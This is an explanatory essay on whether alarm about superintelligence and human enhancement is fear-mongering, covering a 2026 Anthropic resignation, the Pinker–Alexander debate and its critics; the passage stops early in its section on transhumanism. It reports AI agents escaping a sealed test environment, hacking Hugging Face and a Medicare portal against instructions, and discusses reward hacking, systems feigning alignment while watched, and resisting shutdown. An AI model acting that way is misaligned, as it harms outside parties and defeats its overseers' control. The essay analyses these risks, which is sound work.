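# Fear of Transhumanism and Superintelligence: Whether It Is Fear-Mongering, and How to Discuss It Without Polarisation

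## What the charge of fear-mongering says

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Transhumanism is the view that using technology to transcend human biological limits is desirable, and that people should be free to do so. Both frighten many people. Some critics attribute that fear to fear-mongering by companies, campaigners and the press, while others see it as a response to real dangers.

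The AI half of this dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent about three years training AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express their fear in private (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

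Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) included his qualification that the risk from current models is low. His worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin,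 2026) reports support from outside the companies too. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views.

Anthropic gave no corporate response at first. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political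 ploy for major players*. Sacks had been making the underlying charge for about a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in words that Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted. (Regulatory capture is what happens when a company bends the rules of its industry to its own advantage.)

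The charge also came from the left. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) treated the warnings as a way to attract investment, and Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) called extinction by AI a story that the industry itself had imposed. These critics agree that the alarm serves somebody's purpose, but they agree on little else.

### Two fears that travel together

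An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers machines holding power permanently, even if everyone survives, but not a catastrophe that kills millions and from which civilisation recovers. Speakers often blur this distinction. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, whereas Marks wrote more broadly of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert complained in the newsletter Interconnects that people in the debate use "existential risk" for very different things. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

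Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond what health requires. For example, a drug that treats memory loss becomes an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to outperform classmates. Brain implants for healthy people and genetic changes to embryos would also count. Transhumanists welcome such uses. Their main opponents, bioconservatives, want to restrict enhancement because they think it threatens something valuable in human nature.

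A person can fear superintelligence without having an opinion about transhumanism, but the two subjects share a history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book behind much of the current argument about extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would surpass human intelligence and that humans would merge with them.

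The hopes overlap too. A machine that could out-think every scientist might cure ageing, which many transhumanists want, and Jacobin describes the feared superintelligence as the "dark obverse" of the hoped-for one. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar point with more hostility in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which attributes to some AI leaders a faith in which superintelligence will "either heal the world or destroy it". Transhumanism and superintelligence also both raise the prospect that people alive today will be surpassed or replaced, whether by much-altered descendants or by machines.

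The two fears are still about different things. The warnings of September 2026 were of mass death caused by AI systems that nobody could control and that most of the victims had no say in building. Objections to enhancement are more about fairness, pressure to conform and the loss of something human, and the change would probably come slowly, through the choices of patients and parents. So if the alarm over AI turned out to be baseless, the objections to enhancement would be roughly as strong as before, and vice versa.

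### Four claims in one accusation

Fear-mongering means arousing more fear than the speaker's evidence supports, knowingly or carelessly, usually for some gain. By this definition, a sincere person can be a fear-monger through carelessness, and a person who makes money from a warning is not a fear-monger if the evidence supports it.

People who make the charge usually run several claims together, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

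- Some speakers exaggerate. A critic who wants to show this has to compare what the speakers said with what they knew, for instance from private messages or internal test results.
- They gain by it. The evidence here is money, votes, favourable rules or attention, and it has to concern the particular person who is speaking.
- Their words cause the public's fear. This takes some estimate of what people would have feared anyway, from an experiment or from surveys before and after.
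- The fear is therefore unfounded. Only evidence about the technology can establish this: what the systems do, how fast they improve and whether anyone can control them.

On the charge of exaggeration, several critics accept that the speakers are sincere. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Lambert calls Coxon genuine. That makes deliberate lying unlikely, but the speakers could still have been careless. Lambert says that many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Coxon also gave the public little to check. A reporter at Fortune (2026) asked for "receipts", and the editors at Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", even though they thought it reckless not to take them seriously.

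Others have given figures similar to Hubinger's. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. These answers are still guesses, though. The questions also set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than the similar numbers suggest.

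The evidence that speakers gain from their warnings is stronger for some than for others. Coxon said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He does still hold equity in OpenAI. The companies, however, saw the post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

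The critics also disagree about what the companies gain. Sacks says it is favourable regulation, while Seymour says it is investment. Newport doubts that money explains much, because he thinks the companies could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on revenue. He suspects ideology instead. Trump meant to mock the executives when he asked whether industry leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them, but the question is fair, and it makes simple greed a less convincing explanation.

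Similar warnings have reached audiences of very different sizes, which is evidence against the idea that alarming words alone create alarm. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had taken second place to products, drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", his post reached about 1 million in two days. Coxon said much the same and passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026) compiled these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and suggests that the audience had changed more than the message had. In the months between, most of the US public had turned against new data centres, and over the summer AI agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems. However, view counts measure only reach, not how many people changed their minds.

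Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named the availability cascade. People repeat a claim they have heard, and the more often they hear it, the more plausible they find it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so even if a critic proved that Coxon's post had frightened fifty million people, that would not show whether they were right to be frightened.

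Settling that requires looking at the AI systems themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by Lambert's account OpenAI took weeks to learn of some of the hacks. This is good evidence that developers can lose track of the systems they are testing, but much weaker evidence that some later system could kill everyone. Lambert argues that nobody has proved that self-improvement leads to that outcome. Some critics think the fear is misdirected more than unfounded. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the extinction story will miss other real risks, such as economic upheaval.

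### The salesman and the fire

Suppose a man who sells fire alarms rings the doorbell and shouts that the house is burning down, when in fact a pan has caught fire in the kitchen. He has exaggerated, he stands to gain by selling an alarm, and he has frightened a householder who was calm until he spoke. All three charges against him are true, but there is still a fire in the kitchen. Logicians call it a circumstantial *ad hominem* when someone rejects a claim merely because the speaker has an interest in it.

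It would still be sensible to ask what the man sells, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the chance that a house is on fire on a given afternoon is 1 in 1,000. A neighbour with nothing to sell reports 90 percent of real fires and gives a false alarm for one in 10,000 houses that are not burning. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a fire, 1 to 999, by how many times likelier the report is if the fire is real. The neighbour's report is 9,000 times likelier, so it raises the chance of a fire to about 90 percent. The salesman also reports 90 percent of real fires, but he shouts "fire" at one in ten houses that are not burning. His report is only nine times likelier if the fire is real, so it raises the chance to only about 0.9 percent.

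So a motive can justify a very large discount, but the salesman's word still raises the chance of a fire about ninefold. It would be evidence against a fire only if he were more likely to shout at a house that is not burning than at one that is. The discount also applies only to his bare word. If he points to smoke coming from under the kitchen door, what he sells hardly matters, because anyone can see the smoke.

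Much of the testimony of September 2026 was assertion without supporting evidence. Employees see models before the public does, and outsiders cannot check their impressions, so it is reasonable to ask what they stand to gain and what biases they may have apart from any gain. Lambert notes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, which does not guarantee that their next forecast is right. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to join an AI company and stay, which may partly explain why senior staff worry most. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to independent evidence, since it happened to another company and does not rest on anyone's impressions, but it supports a narrower claim than one about human extinction.

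### Disagreement and hostility

Polarisation is the movement of opinion into two opposed camps. Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, which concerns what people think about a question, from affective polarisation, which concerns how they feel about people on the other side. People can disagree sharply about AI while trusting each other's honesty, or loathe each other over fairly small differences of opinion.

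Both forms appeared in September. One reader of Interconnects answered Lambert's post point by point, arguing among other things that the Hugging Face attack already demonstrated a substantial risk of losing control, and guessed that the two of them expected different things of future systems. Evidence could narrow a disagreement like that. Other responses do not bear on how likely extinction is. Lambert describes people who went through Coxon's account metadata and personal circumstances to discredit him. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, and that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Newport, who wants the companies to stop building their riskiest agents and so has little in common with Trump on policy, called the Anthropic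 engineers' rhetoric "deranged" and told readers that they should be angry.

The accusation of fear-mongering can belong to either kind of dispute. If a critic names a speaker, a statement and the missing evidence, the speaker can reply by producing that evidence. When the accusation is aimed at a whole camp, it mostly gives people a reason to stop listening. Those who believe Coxon resigned for show, for example, can dismiss his arguments without weighing them. The opposite accusation, that anyone who plays down the danger does so for money, has the same effect. This is hard on people whose views fall in between. Lambert, one of them, wrote after the episode that it had become "a very narrow path" to believe in AI risks without worrying about extinction.

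## Three views of the alarm about superintelligence

Whether the public is more frightened than it should be depends on what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will keep control of them. Some critics think the alarm is unfounded, because superintelligence is a confused idea or far beyond what AI companies can build. Others think it is misdirected, because AI already does serious harm and talk of extinction distracts from that harm. A third group thinks the alarm is warranted and wants people to judge its argument on the merits, whoever repeats it. These camps overlap. Newport and Ball, for instance, both dismiss the extinction story but still want someone to restrain the companies.

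### Pinker on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues against the alarm in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science excerpted as *We're told to fear robots*. He describes intelligence as a collection of devices, each suited to particular problems. People are equipped to find food and win friends, while computers can sort millions of accounting records. Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single substance, of which animals have a little and humans have more. On that view, a future machine will have so much of it that it will treat humans as humans have treated animals.

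Pinker sharpened this argument in an exchange on Aaronson's blog, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), where he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, depends on the league's rules and on whether the player is trying to win. On this definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and "smarter than humans in every way" means little unless someone specifies what the system is smarter at.

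Pinker also argues that faster thinking does not by itself produce knowledge. People gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world. Even a machine that had read the whole internet would still have to run experiments, and thinking faster would not make clinical trials or particle accelerators produce data any sooner.

Pinker's main opponent has been Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he said such debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are preposterous. Alexander (2026) replied in October in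 *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which offered arguments and also attacked Pinker's public writing as "dishonorable".

Alexander's answer on intelligence starts from common sense. GPT-6, one of OpenAI's language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass humans. He says the argument needs no deeper theory of intelligence.

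Alexander does have evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a statistic called *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

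In 2022, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure but does not explain how a car moves. That is correct, but it doesn't help him much here, because Alexander only needs to predict. Someone who knows only the horsepower of two cars can still make a decent guess about which will win a race. A better objection is that the correlation among AI models has an obvious cause. Developers give each generation more computing power and data, and they want it to be good at many things at once. The next model will therefore probably be better at most things people do at a keyboard. The correlation is weaker evidence that it will be better at running a laboratory, or at unloading a dishwasher, which Pinker in 2018 called a harder engineering problem than driving a car.

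It also doesn't follow that some model will pass humans just because each model is better than the last. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising but never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but answers that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling just below human ability. That seems right, but nobody has a compelling argument for putting it far above human ability either, so the track record matters a lot.

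### Pinker's predictions and the results of 2026

Pinker has a bad record of predicting AI progress. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was collecting simple questions that language models got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly.

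Pinker wrote in the same essay that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2023), he said that chatbots at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander quotes him as doubting that the technology would "improve exponentially".

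Pinker also hedged in 2022, writing that even if larger models avoided the old blunders, this would not show that they use language as people do or that they were approaching general intelligence. The failed forecasts therefore do not refute his definition, but they suggest that it is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, since he relied on it several times and underestimated progress each time.

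The hardest result for him came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. The agents' combined running time was about a hundred years.

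This is close to a thought experiment that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, put to Pinker in 2022. Aaronson imagined software that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. It would cover the ten years between special and general relativity in under four days. If there were thousands of copies, along with similar software for other great minds, the original humans would have little left to do in science except understand the results and carry them out. Aaronson concluded that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and that whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

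Pinker was not persuaded. He replied that Einstein himself was not brilliant in many areas, including parts of physics. Einstein was not at his best on quantum theory, Pinker said, and proposed a world government as the remedy for war. He added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so raw speed helps little. Suppose every extra element in a theory doubles the number of candidates. A machine that searches a thousand times faster can then handle theories with only about ten more elements, because ten doublings multiply the candidates by 1,024. Aaronson answered that this changes the example, in which the simulated Einstein is already as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the possibilities before he is sped up.

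Events in mathematics have supported Aaronson's view, but mathematics is also the easiest case for him, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The Navier–Stokes result does not weaken Pinker's point that experiments take time, which anyone who expects AI to cure every disease within a few years still has to answer.

His point is a better reason to expect slow progress than to expect little danger. Waiting for experiments would slow down an AI that had to invent a new technology before it could do harm, but it would do little to slow one that used existing technology. An AI system that breaks into computers, for example, needs no new physics and can find out almost at once whether an attempt has worked.

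### What the companies can build, and who should be believed

Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* makes a narrower claim than Pinker does. Newport is willing to suppose that superintelligence might be possible, but says that nobody knows how to build it, that many key innovations are missing, and that making language models larger will not be enough. AI companies expect their models to supply the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without the technical details.

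The age of the idea is not evidence against it. The missing detail is a fairer complaint, though a weaker one after September 2026. A system has now found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, so the fact that nobody yet knows how to do something is less reason than before to think a model cannot do it. One of Newport's readers made a similar objection, saying that the leading models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of non-verbal reasoning, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another commenter answered that such benchmarks are well-contained knowledge checks and do not measure raw intelligence.

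AI research probably falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and a great deal of computing power, but they don't have to wait years for patients to recover. It is therefore hard to infer from Navier–Stokes alone how much AI can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a large effect soon. If its forecast comes true, Newport's most confident claim will have been wrong. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the group predicted in November 2026 that, on the current path, an AI able to match the research staff of the leading companies would arrive during 2027.

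The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in why the public believes the industry at all. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but complains that interviewers didn't press them hard enough. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks CNN should then have asked whether he had anything more. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 percent either, and Ball suspects he had no basis for the figure.

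Ball applies the same standard to optimists. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and Ball says this leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, but his claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. In his article for Prospect, Ball argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that the companies now believe it. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

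Some of this is persuasive. People don't learn how governments, armies or epidemics behave by training language models, and anyone who predicts extinction is making predictions about all three. But AI staff do know something about how fast the systems are improving and how well their makers understand them, and both are relevant to the danger.

People outside the companies are also concerned. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that the worry did not start as company publicity, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because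 academics who build AI systems have no special training in forecasting catastrophes.

### The case that the alarm is misdirected

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient distraction from known harms, whether or not the executives are sincere. Her examples of these harms include data centres, AI in warfare and the fortunes that AI is making for a few executives. She is also suspicious of the timing, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined the calls for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

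Others describe different ways the apocalyptic story might help the industry. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher whom Ball cites, says it may obscure present dangers even if nobody intends it to. The present dangers Ball lists include fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, two claims that leave little for voters to decide if they accept them.

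The fullest version of the argument dates from 2023, when Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers from Google and two Montreal universities, published a response in the magazine Noema to a one-sentence statement. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers accepted that such an extinction was possible. But they argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so a new global priority takes attention from existing ones, including mass surveillance, military misuse, disinformation and job losses.

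Some of the remedies also conflict. Rules against releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but Richards and colleagues point out that the same rules might make it harder to inspect the companies' models or prevent monopolies.

They compared the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the smallest chance of hell outweighs everything else. They argued that people do not set priorities this way in practice. An asteroid could destroy civilisation, yet governments spend little on preventing an impact because the chance is so low.

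The comparison works only if extinction by AI is very unlikely, as the people who made it said in 2023. A 10 percent chance of losing everyone within ten years would be worrying without any appeal to infinities, and if astronomers announced those odds for an asteroid, governments would presumably set aside much of their other work. This version of the argument will therefore not convince people who believe Hubinger's figure.

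Lennard's version can be right even if the risk is large, but only if talk of extinction reduces action on other harms. Researchers can test that effect on audiences by experiment. Her own examples don't settle the question. If opposition to data centres was growing when the executives spoke, they had a reason to change the subject, but that does not show that they succeeded.

The two groups of critics have surprisingly little to do with each other, given that they oppose the same companies. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why activists against extinction and protesters against data centres seemed so disconnected, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. Yet some measures would suit both groups. Richards and colleagues themselves thought nearly everyone could agree to keep autonomous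 AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

### The argument that the alarm is warranted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They answer the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website. They write that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that this is irrelevant to how smart machines would behave. They also say they were warning people before the AI companies existed, and that they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They ask readers to judge the argument itself.

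The critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with people who said their AI work would destroy the world, but found no standard argument or single text to respond to. Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes closer than most to providing one. In brief, the argument is that AI systems acquire aims nobody chose and become far more capable than people, who then fail to correct them in time.

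In the claim about aims, an "aim" is a result that a system reliably steers towards, whether or not it feels anything. The claim starts from how developers make these systems. They give a language model a huge number of tasks and adjust billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They don't write a goal into it, and different aims can produce the same good score. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its program passes a set of tests. The system might learn to write good programs, or to make the tests pass by any available means. As long as honest work is the easiest way to pass, the developers can't tell from the scores which aim it has learned.

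Pinker objected in Popular Science that intelligence and motivation are separate. He argued that humans are intelligent and also like to dominate because evolution is competitive, but that a machine designed by people could just as easily be a selfless servant. He compared the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

He is right that a very intelligent machine could be harmless, but those who are worried do not assume that it would want to dominate anyone. A system will be better able to achieve almost any aim if nobody switches it off and it has more money, computers or access. For example, the test-passing system scores nothing after a shutdown. The dispute is therefore about whether developers know how to produce the selfless servant. Hubinger, whose job is to work on this, said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan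 for doing it with a superintelligence.

Pinker also objected to stories in which a machine takes an order too literally, such as one that is told to make paper clips and turns human bodies into them. He wrote that a machine clever enough to do that would be clever enough to understand what people had meant. This is a good reply to those stories, and the ability of current chatbots to follow loosely worded requests supports it. But it does not answer the argument about training, which is that a system may understand what people meant and still pursue something else.

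**The most contested step is the claim that people will fail to correct the systems in time.** Engineers find and fix faults in every technology, and Pinker expects developers to do the same with AI, testing it before use and adjusting it as they go. He finds it absurd that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing how it worked.

People who fear the worst reply that testing may fail when it is most needed, because a capable system with an aim its makers would object to does better by behaving well while they are watching. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, describes such a system. As Pinker summarises it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and exterminates humanity once people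 are in its way. The story is consistent but hard to test, because good behaviour fits both a safe system and one that is waiting.

AI's dependence on people is a more concrete obstacle. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whom Pinker quotes, pointed out that an AI with a brilliant design for a faster chip would still need a factory, with materials from all over the world. Richards and colleagues added that AI depends on people for power stations, mines and cables, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. They thought the danger would become realistic only if the whole supply chain ran without human labour, and that each big step in that direction would give people a chance to intervene. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of the exchange, Alexander expects people to give up this advantage voluntarily by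 handing more and more over to machines. Neither side can prove its case today, but anyone can watch the automation of mines and chip factories.

Even if correction failed, it would not follow that everyone dies. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, presumes that superintelligent machines will eventually exist, but says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how motive and superintelligence would together lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak on this point, and thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about war.

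A defender might answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. But losing at chess is a single, well-defined event, whereas humanity could lose to AI with billions of people still alive. Marcus's objection therefore counts heavily against the claim that AI will kill everyone, but less against the possibility of permanent rule by machines, which is also an existential risk.

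### Where a figure like 10 percent comes from

Ball reports that Hinton, on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable". In November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris went further. He put the chance at perhaps 20 percent that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg). Pinker calls Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points", which Robbins counts in his favour.

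Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, because there are none. But an example with invented numbers helps show how reasonable people end up so far apart. Someone might give an 80 percent chance that AI far surpasses people in the period in question, and a 50 percent chance to each of three further steps, each assuming the ones before it: the systems have dangerous aims nobody chose, correction fails, and the result is extinction or permanent loss of control. Multiplied together, these give 10 percent.

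Someone else might agree with all of this except the probability that correction fails, and put that at 1 percent instead of 50. The total would then be 0.2 percent, one-fiftieth of the earlier figure. The second person will probably think the first hysterical, and the first will probably call the second reckless, although they agree on three of the four numbers.

The inputs are still judgements, so Ball's suspicion of the totals is reasonable. But if Hubinger or Pinker published a breakdown like this, critics could at least dispute a particular number. Shlegeris's estimate has the separate merit of including a date.

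### What the break-ins of 2026 are evidence for

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped a supposedly sealed test environment. Reports of other incidents followed. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and a commenter on Newport's post mentioned escapes by models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series. The three camps mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what it means.

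People who think the fear of extinction is unfounded blame the Hugging Face attack on bad security. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cited by Ball, points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Operators could have switched the model off at any time had they been paying attention. Newport calls the experiment negligent and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

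Those who think the alarm is misdirected see the incidents as an ordinary danger that needs ordinary remedies. Korman argues that the laboratories' fixation on a coming machine god makes that danger worse. Newport agrees, arguing that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. Ball adds that headlines about a model "gone rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the software. The report OpenAI commissioned described the agents as coordinators and recruiters, and the linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that it did not hold the corporation to any norms of conduct.

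Coxon and others who think the alarm is warranted see the model's behaviour as an early example of what they fear. According to Ball's account of Coxon's CNN interview, the model acted against its engineers' instructions to complete a task that people had given it, and this required no malice.

Mitchell's account of the security failures and Coxon's reading are compatible, and together they weaken one of Pinker's arguments. Pinker found it incredible that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would be careless enough to release it without proper checks. If Mitchell is right, a leading company did something like this with a much weaker system. It was also slow to notice some of the hacks, which makes it less reassuring that the company could have switched the system off, since someone would first have to notice a reason to.

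On the other hand, the incidents are weak evidence that people could not control a system if they tried, because the safeguards were off and nobody was watching closely. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much stronger support if agents broke in with the safeguards on, while attentive operators tried and failed to stop them. Pinker and Newport's view would gain support if more capable agents stayed inside properly built test environments for several years.

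### The facts in dispute

The disagreements about capability and control are partly about these questions, which have answers even if nobody knows them yet:

- **Does skill at mathematics and code carry over to work with slow feedback from the physical world?** Pinker expects experiments to hold AI back. Rapid AI-led advances in fields that depend on laboratories would count against him.
- **Can AI systems supply the research ideas needed to build much more capable successors?** Newport says that the companies are many innovations away, while the AI Futures Project expects an AI researcher at the level of company staff in 2027.
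- **Does ordinary training leave capable systems with aims that their makers did not choose, and would testing reveal it?** This is the question on which better methods for inspecting the inside of a model would help most, since good behaviour alone can't settle it.
- **How long will AI depend on people for chips, power and repairs, and would people use that leverage in time?**

The dispute over misdirection is also about whether hearing about extinction makes the public and lawmakers do less about surveillance, weapons and jobs. Someone could think it does and still believe the danger of extinction is real.

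## The dispute over transhumanism and human enhancement

Transhumanists think that parents should normally be free to choose enhancements for their future children as well as for themselves. Bioconservatives want governments to ban much of this. Lilley (2013) points out in *Transhumanism and Society* that bioconservatives are an odd alliance, ranging from the religious right to the secular left. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, for instance, admires people's natural endowments and doesn't want artificial ones to compromise them.

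The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes a middle position. He supports moderate enhancement, which would bring people close to the best that humans can now do, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, gives a clear example of radical enhancement, in which technology inside the body lets someone run like a cheetah. Nothing like this is possible yet. Much of the fear is therefore about the future, but some objections would hold even if all the predicted outcomes were good.

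### Fukuyama on equal rights

In 2004 the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight writers which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who sat on the US President's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism. The superlative in the famous phrase "the world's most dangerous idea" therefore came from the magazine's question.

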